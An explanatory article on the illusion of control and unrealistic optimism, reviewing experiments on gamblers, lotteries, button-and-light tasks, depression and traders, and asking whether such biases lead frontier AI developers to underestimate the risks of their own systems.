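# Illusion of control and unrealistic optimism among technology developers

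## What the two biases are and how they differ

The illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate one's influence over an outcome. It is clearest when a person has no influence at all, as when a craps player throws the dice hard to get a high number. Unrealistic optimism is the tendency to expect a better personal future than the facts or statistics justify, as when nearly every couple getting married expects to stay together. Psychologists have studied both since the 1970s. One influential view, set out in *Illusion and Well-Being* (Taylor and Brown, 1988), is that both are normal features of human thinking and help people to be content and to care about others.

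A bias that benefits a person may still do harm when that person is responsible for a dangerous machine. Frontier AI builders are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the people who work there. They estimate the risks of systems they designed themselves. Do they underestimate those risks given the evidence, and if so, is either bias the reason? Research on drivers, traders, surgeons, entrepreneurs, chief executives and engineers is relevant, but people often use "overconfidence" to mean several different errors, which require quite different evidence to prove.

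### Influence and expectation

The psychologist Ellen Langer coined the term "illusion of control" after running a series of studies in which she added features of skilled play, such as choice and practice, to games of pure chance. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined it as an expectation of "a personal success probability inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". This definition refers to success but not control, so it also covers a lottery player who overrates the chance of winning through bad arithmetic, without believing they influenced the draw.

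Later writers usually define the illusion in terms of control itself. *What is unrealistic optimism?* (Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic, 2017) describes it as an exaggerated belief in one's capacity to control external events. This definition suits technology better because engineers nearly always have some influence over what they build, so any error is in how much they think they have. Perceived control is the influence a person believes they have over an event, and the illusion is the part of it that exceeds their actual influence.

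Unrealistic optimism can be absolute or comparative. Absolute optimism is measured against an objective standard, such as the actual outcome, as when a student expects an A and gets a C. Comparative optimism means rating one's own risk as lower than the average peer's. A person can show comparative optimism and absolute pessimism about the same risk. Jefferson and colleagues give the example of a woman who thinks she is less likely than other women to get breast cancer but puts her own risk higher than a risk calculator's estimate.

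Both forms differ from dispositional optimism, which is a general expectation that things will turn out well. *Exploring the Causes of Comparative Optimism* (Shepperd, Carroll and colleagues, 2002) reports that most studies find little or no correlation between dispositional and comparative optimism. An engineer who is generally pessimistic can still think their own firm is less likely than others to have an accident.

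### One engineer, three answers

Suppose an engineer estimates a 1% chance that her system will fail in a given year, and a 5% chance for comparable systems run by other people. She says she is certain that the true chance for her own system is between 0.5% and 1.5%.

Her 1% estimate alone could be evidence of absolute optimism, but only when compared with an outside standard, most naturally the base rate, which is how often an event happens in the relevant group. If similar systems have failed three times for every hundred years of operation, her 1% looks low, though she may know of a feature that makes her system less likely to fail. The system's own history is of limited help. Ten years without a failure would happen about 90% of the time if the true yearly chance of failure were 1%, and about 60% of the time if it were 5%. A system with a 5% yearly chance of failure would have to run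 for 59 years before the chance of a failure-free record fell below 5%.

Next year's outcome cannot show if the engineer's 1% estimate was right, whether or not the system fails. Jefferson and colleagues imagine a man who believes he has a 1 in 2 chance of throwing a six with a fair die. Even if he throws a six, he was wrong about the odds. Given enough cases, an outsider can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. One would gather all the systems whose engineers said 1% and count how many fail within the year. About one in a hundred would mean the engineers are well calibrated as a group, while three in a hundred would mean they have been too optimistic.

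Her 5% estimate for everyone else brings in comparative optimism. She may be right, since any one person can have knowledge that puts them above or below the average risk. Harris and colleagues (2017) explain in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* that, for this reason, surveys that ask people to compare themselves with the average can reveal optimism in a group but not in a particular member. Imagine that a hundred engineers run the hundred systems in question, and all of them answer as she did. Their answers can't all be right, because a hundred systems that each carry a 1% risk cannot average 5%. We can see this without any failure records, but we can't tell from the answers which engineers are wrong.

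If most but not all of the engineers answer this way, the inference is weaker. For example, if ninety of a hundred systems carry a risk of 1% and the other ten carry a risk of 41%, the average is 5%, and ninety of the engineers are correct to say that their risk is below average.

The gap between her two figures also doesn't show which figure is wrong. Shepperd and colleagues dispute the suggestion, in terms like "unrealistic optimism", that people judge others' risk accurately and underestimate their own. They cite a review of the literature in which the gap came mainly, though not entirely, from overestimating other people's risk. If every comparable system in fact fails at 1% a year, our engineer has judged her own system correctly and overestimated the failure rate of her competitors' systems. An engineer who underestimates her own risk takes too few precautions, whereas one who overestimates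 everyone else's may take the right precautions and still wrongly conclude that the world is safer if she builds the system instead of them.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

The half-point margin raises a separate problem. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, divided what researchers had been calling overconfidence into three:

- Overestimation is believing one's performance or chance of success is better than it is. A student thinks she got five quiz questions right and got three.
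- Overplacement is believing one ranks higher among others than one does. She thinks her score was the best in the class, and half the class beat her.
- Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is accurate. Experimenters ask for a range that is 90% sure to contain, say, the length of the Nile, and such ranges turn out to contain the right answer less than half the time.

The engineer's 1% could be overestimation, since it implies a 99% chance of a year without failure. If she takes the difference between 1% and 5% as proof that she is the better builder, that could be overplacement. Her margin could be overprecision. Estimating a yearly failure rate of about 1% to within half a point, from failure records alone and with the usual 95% confidence, takes roughly 1,500 years of operation, added up across a fleet of similar systems. She might be right about the 1% and still have no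 grounds for the margin. To show that engineers are habitually overprecise, a researcher would collect many such ranges for quantities whose true values are known and count how many miss the true value.

Moore and Healy found that overestimation and overplacement move in opposite directions on many tasks. They explain this without assuming vanity: people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so their guesses shift toward what they expected beforehand, and their guesses about others shift further. Suppose a student expects a score of 5 out of 10 on a quiz. If the quiz is hard and everyone gets 2, she might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the others, which overestimates her score but places her below people who did no better. If it is easy and everyone gets 8, she might guess 7 for herself and 6 for the others, which underestimates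 her score but places her above people who did just as well.

Rare disasters are like the easy quiz, because a year without a disaster is the likely result. Moore and Healy note that people tend to overestimate small risks, such as the risk of dying in the coming year. So an engineer could be too pessimistic about her own system and still too optimistic about how it compares with others. If all systems of this type fail at 0.2% a year, she could overestimate the failure rate of her own system and overestimate the rate for the others even more. A survey finding that builders rate their own systems safer than their rivals' therefore does not show that they underestimate the danger of their own.

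Psychologists disagree about whether some people are overconfident in all three ways. In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) found that the three forms share a common core that is stable in a person over time, although the correlations between single measures tend to be modest. Other experiments have found that a person's overestimation and overplacement vary a good deal from one task to the next, while overprecision is steadier. If Lawson and colleagues are right, a profession could attract or promote people who are overconfident in all three ways. But if the trait is weak, we can infer little about how a founder judges her company's accident risk from evidence that she overrates its prospects.

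All this assumes that the engineer believes her own numbers. Some philosophers have suggested that people in these studies are voicing hopes rather than beliefs, and evidence cannot show a hope to be false. Jefferson and colleagues answer that people act on such statements as they would on beliefs, and lose money as a result in gambling, stock trading and new firms. That seems right for most of the research, but less so for public statements from companies, which also involve the wish to make a good impression, one of the explanations for comparative optimism that Shepperd and colleagues review. The figure a company announces may differ from the one it uses to make decisions.

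### Where control comes in

None of the engineer's answers is about control, so they can't reveal an illusion of it. For that, someone has to ask her why she expects 1% when others face 5%. Say she replies that her monthly manual review of the system accounts for the whole difference. She is then claiming that the review lowers the rate by four percentage points, which can be tested by comparing failure records for similar systems with and without such a review. If the rate is 5% either way, the review has no effect and her sense of control is entirely an illusion. If the review lowers the rate to 3%, she has real control, but only half as much as she believes.

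Her reply also shows why researchers study the two biases together. Believing that one has control is one reason to think oneself safer than other people. Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002), in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, pooled 27 independent samples and found that people who perceived more control over an event were also more optimistic about it, though the strength of the link varied with nationality, whether the participants were students, and how the researchers measured optimism. This correlation doesn't show which belief produces the other. A person can also have one bias without the other. A homeowner who feels sure that a flood will miss her street is optimistic without believing that she controls the flood. An engineer might think that her system would fail 10% of the time without her and 6% with her, when the true rate is 5% in both cases. She believes she lowers the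 failure rate by four percentage points when she has no effect on it, yet she still overestimates the risk.

Researchers can separate the two biases by varying how much control people have. Someone who is optimistic in general should expect good outcomes whether or not they are in control, while someone under an illusion of control should expect them only when they are. McKenna (1993) made this comparison in *It won't happen to me* and found clear evidence for the illusion of control and none for general optimism. This result suggests that some of what surveys record as optimism is a belief in one's own control, which should be strongest in people who directly control the technology.

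### From the engineer to the AI company

The AI researcher Andrew Critch connected these biases to AI in 2018, in a draft passage for a research agenda on AI and human survival. He cut the passage at the request of a prospective co-author and published it years later as *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. Critch was concerned with AI systems so powerful that humanity could not stop their effects after deployment. He argued that without a mature science for recognising such a system, developers would have to rely on intuition, and the illusion of control would make them more likely to miss the danger. Unrealistic optimism could also lead them to think their own system safer than other people's, or to accept that it could hurt somebody without ever picturing themselves among the victims.

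Critch's evidence for these two biases comes from experiments on the general population, and he offers no measurements of AI developers, so his argument is an extrapolation. It also has two problems that the example of the engineer with her 1% does not. First, no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind he describes, so there is no base rate to compare an estimate with and no way to check anyone's calibration on the event itself. Second, a catastrophe that killed everyone would pose the same personal risk to a builder and her rivals, so comparative optimism has to be about whose system would cause it. That leaves less direct evidence, from the record of other professions that judge risks they partly control and from what AI builders have estimated, said and done.

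## Feeling in control of lotteries, dice and coin tosses

The sociologist James Henslin (1967), in *Craps and Magic*, described seventeen dice games that he joined with taxi drivers in St Louis. The drivers knew the odds and usually bet accordingly. For example, a player who must throw a 10 before a 7 will fail two times in three, because two dice can make a 7 in six ways and a 10 in only three. The drivers also believed they could influence the dice. They threw softly for low numbers and hard for high ones, called out the number they needed, and snapped their fingers. One man who needed a 4 and threw a high number complained that he had "shot too hard that time". When Henslin threw the dice quickly on his first night, an experienced player told him to take his time and talk to the dice.

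Henslin inferred these beliefs from what the drivers said and did, and some of that behavior may have been habit or fun. One man's betting is harder to explain that way. He refused to take a shooter's own bet, saying he knew the man too well, then bet with somebody else that the same shooter would fail, even though both bets would have won and lost on the same throws. The drivers understood the odds but evidently still acted as if they could beat them. Henslin could not tell from watching the games what had produced the belief.

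### Four cues from games of skill

Langer, who knew of Henslin's work, suspected that people form this belief when a game of chance resembles a game of skill. In a game of skill, players usually make choices, get involved in the play, compete with an opponent and use familiar materials. Her 1975 experiments tested the effects of all four features.

To test the effect of competition, an experiment had people cut cards against an opponent who acted either confident or nervous. People bet more against the nervous opponent, although nerves don't affect which card comes up.

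Langer's best-known experiment tested whether people value a lottery ticket more when they choose it themselves. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, recount how office workers paid $1 for a ticket, which was a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven of them picked their own card. The experimenter gave each of the other 26 a card matched to one that a chooser had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter asked everyone how much they would sell their ticket for. On average, the choosers wanted $8.67 and the others wanted $1.96.

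To test the effect of familiarity, Langer ran a raffle with 26 tickets that carried either letters of the alphabet or strange symbols. Two days before the draw, an experimenter phoned the participants and offered to swap their ticket for one with a 1 in 21 chance of winning, which would have improved their chances by about a quarter (Chodzyńska and Polak, 2020, *Information about objective probability of a lottery and the illusion of control*). People swapped less often if their ticket had a letter rather than a symbol, and less often if they had chosen it themselves.

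In the involvement study, each participant held a ticket with three numbers. One group learned one number a day over three days, while the other learned all three at once. On the day of the draw, Langer offered to exchange their tickets for ones in a different lottery with obviously better odds. In the first group, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% in the second. The first group also said they were more confident of winning.

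### What a selling price can reveal

Langer defined the illusion as an inflated expectation of success. But Roberts, Hastie and Todorov (2025) point out in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* that none of her measures gave a probability to compare with the true one. The price an owner asks for a ticket depends on how likely they think it is to win and on any other reasons they have for keeping it. If the prices in the ticket study depended only on perceived chances, the people who chose their tickets must have thought them more than four times as likely to win as the other group thought theirs.

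Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, suggest two reasons the prices could have differed without any such mistake. First, people who chose a card probably took a football player they liked, so they wanted more money to give it up. People who were handed a card were less likely to get a favourite. Second, people expect to regret a bad outcome more when they caused it by an active decision. Someone who chose his ticket can imagine selling it and then seeing it win, after he had picked the winner himself. He might ask for more money to take that risk, even though he knows his ticket is no better than any other. Owning a thing also tends to make people reluctant to part with it, but ownership alone can't explain the gap, because both groups owned their tickets.

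Liking and regret could also explain why choosers refused to swap for better odds. They explain the involvement study less well, because the more involved group reported being more confident as well as more reluctant to swap.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the choice effect. In the 1980s Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to reproduce Langer's effects on confidence and betting with simple coin and dice games. In 1995 Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber reported four experiments that tried to replicate the ticket result and a later study that had also found it. None succeeded. They suggested that the two published successes might be among a larger number of attempts, most of which had failed and gone unreported, though they allowed that the effect might be real but inconsistent.

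The average effect across the published research looks much stronger. Presson and Benassi combined the results of the first two decades of experiments in a 1996 meta-analysis. Stefan and David (2013), in *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, pooled later experiments and found a mean effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75), meaning that about 73% of people who receive a cue score higher than the average person who does not. But these experiments tested many different situational and psychological factors, so the average is weak evidence about whether choice in particular has an effect. Their measures also differed so much that Stefan and David thought they might have studied more than one phenomenon. The average could also be too high if failures like Kühberger's were less likely to be published.

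### Whether choosing changes what people believe

Klusowski and colleagues initially expected the choice effect to be robust. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, and published their predictions and planned analyses in advance. In the first experiment, people either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if a computer drew one of them. Choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others rated theirs at 5.45. It made no difference whether the computer drew the winning number before or after people chose. In another experiment, people could stake part of a 50-cent bonus on their number, and both groups staked 21 cents on average. Choice still had no effect when the team made the odds harder to calculate, left them unknown, or replaced the lottery with chocolates of unknown flavour.

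To check whether these measures were too crude to detect an effect, the team ran a lottery in which choice mattered, because the six numbers had chances of winning from 10% to 60%. People who chose their number staked 25 cents, and the others staked 20. When every number had the same 35% chance, both groups staked 18 cents. So the measure could detect a modest difference when people had real control.

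Klusowski and colleagues did find a difference when they hid a prize in one of several identical boxes and asked people for the percentage chance that their box held it. With three boxes, people who chose their own box gave it a 35.6% chance on average, while those who didn't choose gave theirs 32.1%. Most people in both groups gave the correct answer, so the whole gap came from a minority with odd beliefs. The researchers use an example of three lottery tickets to show how such a gap could arise without anyone's belief changing.

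Suppose 400 people see three tickets that are equally likely to win. Three hundred of them believe the chances are equal, while the other hundred think the middle ticket has a 50% chance and the outer two have 25% each. Half of each group choose a ticket, and the other half receive one at random.

- Among the 200 choosers, all 50 who favour the middle ticket take it, and say they have a 50% chance. The other 150 say 33.3%. The average is 37.5%.
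- Among the 200 who receive a ticket, about a third of the 50 who favour the middle ticket get it and say 50%. The rest get an outer ticket and say 25%. Their average is 33.3%, the same as everyone else's.

The choosers are about four percentage points more confident, although nobody has changed their mind about any ticket. Comparing people's estimates for their own tickets can't distinguish this gap from a real illusion. A better test is to ask everyone about all three tickets, take each person's highest estimate, and compare the two groups' averages. In the example, both averages are 37.5%. If choosing a ticket made it seem luckier, the choosers' average would be higher.

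The last two experiments applied this test. The team told everyone that three boxes had equal chances, then asked some people for their estimates before they had a box, some after they had chosen one, and some after they had been given one. Between a quarter and a third of those who answered first gave unequal chances, before any choice could have influenced them. Choosing did not raise the highest estimates in either experiment. In one they averaged 39.9% beforehand, 38.4% after choosing and 39.7% after being given a box, and in the other 38.0%, 37.3% and 40.6%. One weakness is that the gap the team wanted to explain, between choosers' and non-choosers' estimates for their own boxes, was only a point or less in these two experiments and no longer statistically significant.

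Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the last experiment with 3,064 people, about five times as many, and excluded anyone who misunderstood the task. The share of people who gave at least one box a chance outside 33% to 34% was 20.7% among those who answered before they had a box, 22.2% among those who had been given one and 22.0% among those who had chosen one. The researchers calculated that the data for the last two groups were 50 times as probable if choosing had no effect as if it had one.

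They also found that the roughly one-fifth of people who gave unequal chances scored higher on a test of passive superstition, the belief that forces such as fate or the stars decide what happens, whatever a person does. The test asked, for example, whether horoscopes are right too often to be a coincidence. The odds of giving unequal chances rose by about 9% with each additional point, even after the team accounted for gambling habits. Careless answers might have contributed to both the higher scores and the unequal chances, and a correlation cannot show that superstition caused the uneven estimates. Someone can also be superstitious in this way without feeling in control of anything.

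Clark and Wohl accept that choosing by itself changes very little, but they doubt that Langer ever claimed otherwise. Lottery players pick family birthdays because they already think of those numbers as special. Clark and Wohl see choice as one of several things that can amplify an existing sense that the game involves more than chance. The box experiments count against this milder claim too, since people who thought one box luckier did not think so more strongly after choosing. However, Wohl and Enzle (2002), in *The deployment of personal luck*, found that people who had a choice in a game of chance felt luckier and rated their chances higher. Existing beliefs about lucky options could also produce that result, and the much larger experiments since then make it hard to argue that choice by itself creates an illusion of control.

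### Familiarity, involvement and competition

The effect of familiarity has not replicated well either. Chodzyńska and Polak had 120 Polish students each choose one of 25 cards, marked with either letters or runes, and then rate how much they believed they would win, from 0% to 100%. The average was 30% with letters and 31% with runes. In case the effect required a complete alphabet, they repeated the experiment with all 32 Polish letters, and familiarity again made no difference.

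Both averages were far above the true chance of 4%. Students who saw this figure stated in bold red type gave an average of 22%, against 40% for students who could have worked it out from the number of cards but did not see it stated. The wording of the question may have invited people to express hope as well as expectation. Still, stating the odds plainly removed about half of the excess over the true chance.

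Neither Klusowski and colleagues nor Monson and colleagues tested involvement or competition, and both teams say these cues might still produce an illusion of control. The evidence for competition comes mainly from Langer's card game. There is somewhat more evidence for involvement, though researchers disagree about how it works. Martinez, Bonnefon and Hoskens reported in 2009 that active involvement made people take more risks in a gambling game, but not because they felt in control.

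Real gambling is more absorbing than a single guess about a box. After their disappointing experiments, Ladouceur's team asked experienced gamblers to think aloud while playing a slot machine or roulette, and classified most of the gamblers' remarks about the game as irrational. Clark and Wohl describe slot machines with a button that stops the reels. The machine sets the result when the spin starts, so the button can't change it, but they say many gamblers feel that they caused a win by pressing it. People may well feel in control while they are acting but deny it when an experimenter asks them for a number. But this evidence comes mostly from gamblers, who may already have had such beliefs.

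Some evidence also hints that the illusion weakens when conditions are closer to those of a serious decision. Klusowski and colleagues kept their prizes small because an earlier experiment had suggested that the illusion appears more readily with 50 cents at stake than with $5. *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty* cites work by Koehler and others in which the illusion was fragile when people faced a series of gambles instead of one.

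### Early wins and lucky guesses

In 1975 Langer also published a study with Jane Roth in which people predicted thirty coin tosses. The experimenters had secretly arranged for everyone to be right fifteen times, and varied only the order. One group was right on seven of the first eight tosses, another on two of the first eight, and a third had its correct predictions spread evenly. Afterwards, the group that had been right early rated its own skill at predicting coin tosses higher than the other groups rated theirs.

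*Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used the same sequences in an online version with 289 people and an animated coin. Early winners remembered about 1.5 more correct guesses than late winners, and expected to get nearly six more right in the next 100 tosses. These differences were a little under 0.4 standard deviations, less than half the average of 0.89 that Stefan and David calculated from four earlier studies. None of the comparisons between early and late winners met the team's target for strength of evidence, and only the difference in remembered wins passed its stricter test of statistical significance. Eben and colleagues regard this as a successful replication, and suggest that people may find it easier to believe they can predict a coin in front of them than one on a screen.

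The clearest difference was in remembered wins, but a person can misremember a score without feeling any control over it. Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro (2013) had already raised this objection in *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency*. They had 334 people play a football-themed gambling game in which everyone won 8 of 48 rounds. They then asked the players how far skill, practice or strategy explained the wins, rather than relying on remembered scores. People who won late claimed more control than people who won early, the reverse of Langer and Roth's result. A run of late wins may make players feel that they have learned how to play, while a run of late losses suggests that their strategy does not work. Four earlier studies had found a stronger illusion of control after early wins, and one had found it after late wins, so the order of wins probably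 either matters less than Langer and Roth thought or has an effect that depends on the game.

The number of wins has a more consistent effect. Roberts and colleagues asked more than 12,000 people to predict five fair coin tosses, using real coins in two of their five experiments. By chance, most people guessed two or three correctly, and a few guessed all five or none. The team then asked how many of another twenty tosses they would predict correctly. Everyone should have said ten, but forecasts rose by between 0.7 and 1.2 for each additional correct guess, depending on the experiment. In the three experiments that let people choose how big a risk to take on the next five tosses, the luckier ones took bigger risks. Paying people for correct guesses did not change the pattern, and luck affected people who understood probability well as strongly as those who did not.

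These results only partly reflect an illusion of control. The luckiest people often expected just slightly more than ten correct guesses, while the unluckiest expected a total further below ten, especially with a virtual coin. If people generally felt in control of chance, even the unlucky should have expected to do well. People seem to treat a few random results as information about themselves, whether or not the results are flattering. The effect was stronger among people who had switched more often between heads and tails, which gave them more opportunity to notice an apparent connection between their choices and the results.

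People can also give themselves too much credit because they underestimate how often they would succeed by chance. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance neglect in performance judgments*, asked 1,387 people in China and the United States to judge practices such as predicting the sex of an unborn baby. A guess is right about half the time, but many participants thought guessing would do worse. Anyone who makes this mistake will overrate a method that is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

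The evidence that success causes false confidence is thus stronger than the evidence for choice or familiarity, and technology developers experience success constantly. The engineer with the monthly review could make the same error. If similar systems run without failure in 95 years out of 100 but she believes the figure is 80, an ordinary run of good years will look to her like proof that her review works.

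## Misjudging partial control, in the laboratory and on the trading floor

Engineers, traders and surgeons, unlike dice players, usually have some influence over their results. To find out whether they overrate it, a researcher has to know how much they really have. That is almost never possible outside a laboratory, as Msetfi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*. Psychologists have therefore done much of this research with buttons and lights, which let them set the true amount of control.

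### How much a button does

The usual measure of control is contingency, or ΔP, which is the probability of an outcome after an action minus its probability without the action. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, calculate it from four counts. Over a series of rounds, *a* is the number in which a person acts and the outcome follows, and *b* is the number in which they act and it doesn't. The outcome occurs without the action in *c* rounds, and neither occurs in *d* rounds. Then:

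ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

Suppose a person can press a button or leave it alone in each of 40 rounds, and then sees whether a light comes on. They press it in half of the rounds. With the first button in the table, the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not they press it. The second button affects the light.

| | Pressed: light on / off | Not pressed: light on / off | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
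| First button | 15 / 5 | 15 / 5 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |
| Second button | 15 / 5 | 5 / 15 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 |

The light comes on after 15 of the 20 presses with either button, so pressing feels the same. A person can learn that the first button does nothing only from the rounds in which they don't press it.

People are often fairly accurate on such tasks, but they give too much weight to rounds in which they act and the outcome follows. Matute and colleagues describe two conditions that make these coincidences common: frequent success and frequent action. People claim more control over a light that comes on 75% of the time than over one that comes on 25% of the time, even when the button affects neither. Over 100 rounds in which ΔP is zero, someone who presses 80 times while the light comes on 80% of the time will see about 64 presses followed by a light. Someone who presses 20 times while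 the light comes on 20% of the time will see about four.

Acting often also leaves few rounds without action for comparison. Someone who presses the button in 36 of the 40 rounds sees what the light does by itself in only four. If the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not the button is pressed, there is about a one in four chance that it will come on in two or fewer of those four rounds, and the useless button will then seem to raise the probability by about 25 percentage points or more. Someone who presses every time can't calculate ΔP at all. Nor can an engineer who has reviewed her system every month since its launch, if she looks only at her own records.

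Matute's team tested the effect of frequent action by giving participants either a large or a small supply of a useless drug for fictitious patients. Participants who saw the drug given more often believed more strongly that it worked, and the frequency mattered more than whether they treated the patients themselves or watched someone else do it. In another experiment, people gave a useless drug more often when it had no side effects, and became more convinced that it worked. The team also ran a simple learning algorithm, the Rescorla–Wagner model, on the same kind of data. It was slowest to learn that the action made no difference (ΔP = 0) when both the action and the outcome were frequent. The algorithm contains nothing like self-esteem, so this mistake doesn't require vanity.

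Misjudging control can affect what people do next. In the light-bulb experiments of *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* (2020), more frequent success led people to claim more control, and those who claimed more control persisted longer as the rewards dwindled.

Thompson (1999), in *Illusions of Control*, proposes that people judge their control with a shortcut, the control heuristic, rather than by calculating anything like ΔP. The heuristic combines their intention to bring about the outcome with the connection they see between their action and the outcome. A person who wants the light on, presses the button and sees it come on has both. The shortcut works well enough for opening a door, but it fails when the outcome would have happened anyway, because neither the intention nor the perceived connection depends on what happens when nobody acts. It could also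 lead people to miss real control, since a precaution that prevents an accident leaves no visible event to connect it with.

The drug experiments suggest that seeing a connection between an action and an outcome matters more than intending the outcome. Observers who watched the exact sequence of treatments and recoveries that another participant had produced were about as convinced as that participant that the drug worked. But both groups were judging a drug, and people may judge their own control differently.

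### Depressed students and the green light

Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published the most famous experiments with a button and a light in 1979, to test a theory that depressed people underestimate their influence over the world. They divided college students into depressed and non-depressed groups by self-reported symptoms and asked them how much control they had over the light. Venkatesh, Moulds and Mitchell (2018) recount in *Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample* that the non-depressed students claimed some control over a light that they did not affect. The depressed students' ratings were closer to zero, though still above it. Psychologists called this "depressive realism", and it supported the idea that a little self-delusion is healthy.

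In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) could not replicate the result in preregistered tests of 246 online workers and 134 students. Their 40-round task had three versions, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*. In two, the button did nothing, and the light came on either 25% or 75% of the time. In the third, the button had some effect. Online workers with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control, the opposite of what depressive realism predicts. Among the students, symptoms made little difference.

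In an interview in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, Alloy replied that this was not a direct replication. The new team asked people to rate their control repeatedly instead of once at the end. It screened them for depression in advance, so their mood could have changed by the day of the task. It also repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the weakest findings. Alloy's most serious objection was that the non-depressed participants had shown no illusion of control, so depressed people had no chance to be more accurate.

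An earlier experiment avoids most of these problems. Venkatesh and colleagues compared 28 clinically depressed people with 39 who were not depressed. They assessed depression in the same session, asked for a single rating at the end, and left long gaps between rounds because previous work suggested that long gaps would bring out the effect. The light came on in 30 of the 40 rounds, whether or not participants pressed the button. Both groups overestimated their control, and their ratings did not differ significantly. A modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 67, but Venkatesh and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis in which the average effect of depression was only 0.07 standard deviations.

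If depressed people do sometimes give lower ratings, it may be because they press less often. Matute and colleagues found that depressed people were more passive, and so saw the light coincide with a press less often. They also report that people judge a useless button more accurately when an experimenter tells them to test it by pressing about half the time. But when Venkatesh and colleagues told participants to think like scientists and leave the button alone on some rounds, the illusion persisted.

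### Too high at the bottom, too low at the top

In most of these experiments the button did nothing, so participants could err only by overestimating their control. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, therefore studied people with a great deal of control as well as people with little. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) describes a task in which clicking a mouse could change the colour of a screen. People tended to overestimate their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time. They underestimated it at 85% and were accurate at 100%. Gino and colleagues concluded that people estimate control imperfectly, and that they seem to overestimate it in general only because researchers had concentrated on situations where people have little.

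Random error alone can produce this pattern. Suppose everyone misjudges their control by 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, half upwards and half downwards. If the true figure is 50, they answer 30 or 70, and the average is correct. If it is 0, half answer 20 and the rest, who can't go any lower, answer 0. The average is 10, which looks like an illusion of control. If the true figure is 85, they answer 65 or 100, and the average is 82.5.

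The errors will be larger if people also lean towards their prior expectations, as Moore and Healy propose for judgments of performance. Someone who expects about 50% control, and gives that expectation the same weight as the evidence, will answer 32.5% when their actual control is 15% and 67.5% when it is 85%. Neither explanation fits the accurate answers at 100% control unless people make smaller errors there, which they probably do because a click that works every time is hard to misread.

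Misleading evidence can also give a careful observer an illusion of control. Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, had 48 people move a hidden hand in a circle while watching a dot on a screen. The dot followed the hand in half of the trials and a recording of an earlier movement in the other half. People said they controlled the dot in 88% of the trials where they did and 36% of the trials where they didn't. They made the false claims mostly when the recording happened to resemble what their hand was doing. A statistical model in which people responded only to this resemblance accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how strongly they showed the illusion, and adding a general tendency to claim control barely improved the model. Yon and colleagues present this as proof that the illusion can arise without an inflated view of oneself.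 They leave open whether it usually does, and results from two-second hand movements may not apply to managing a project.

The experiments by Gino and colleagues need a further check because other researchers have alleged that several of Francesca Gino's papers contain falsified data, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators disclose where their data came from, Don Moore wrote in 2024 that Gino had handled all the data files for this paper and that he had never had access to the raw data. He also reported that a preregistered direct replication of the second of its three studies produced largely the same results. The other two studies still depend on the files that Gino handled.

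Cobbs found some independent support for the pattern in a University of North Texas thesis that compared clinically depressed people with others. People again overestimated low control and underestimated high control. Participants seemed to go by how often the light came on instead of by what the button did, which could produce both errors. If pressing a button brings the light on 75% of the time, and the light never comes on otherwise, someone who presses in half of the rounds will see the light in about 38% of all rounds. They may conclude that the button does much less than it does. If the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not they press, the same person may conclude that a useless button does a great deal.

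### Traders who thought they moved the chart

Traders act often, have a lot at stake and see the price move soon after each decision, all of which encourage an illusion of control. In *Trading on illusions*, Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues (2003) gave a computer task to 107 traders in four organizations to test whether those more prone to the illusion do worse at their jobs.

A Bloomberg column by Mark Gilbert, quoted on the website Daily Speculations, describes the test. A line on a chart started at zero and rose or fell every half-second for 50 seconds. The experimenters told the traders that pressing the Z, X or C key might affect the line, and afterwards asked them how much they had influenced it. Some traders realised that the keys did nothing, while others were sure they had been in full control.

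Traders who showed more of the illusion received lower performance ratings from their managers and earned less in total. Both associations were statistically significant, but with 107 people, a simple correlation of about 0.19 would be enough for significance, and one measure would then account for less than 4% of the variation in the other. The real associations may well be stronger, but significance alone doesn't show that they are.

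The comparison also cannot establish that the illusion cost anyone money, because the researchers measured differences that already existed between traders. A trader with a poor grasp of randomness might misread the chart and also make bad trades, without either mistake causing the other. Losing money might also lead traders to cling to the feeling that their actions matter. Managers, who influence both ratings and pay, might mark down a trader who seems too sure of himself even if his trades are sound. Researchers could separate these possibilities by measuring the illusion in new recruits and following their results, or by training some recruits to judge control better and comparing their trading with that of the rest.

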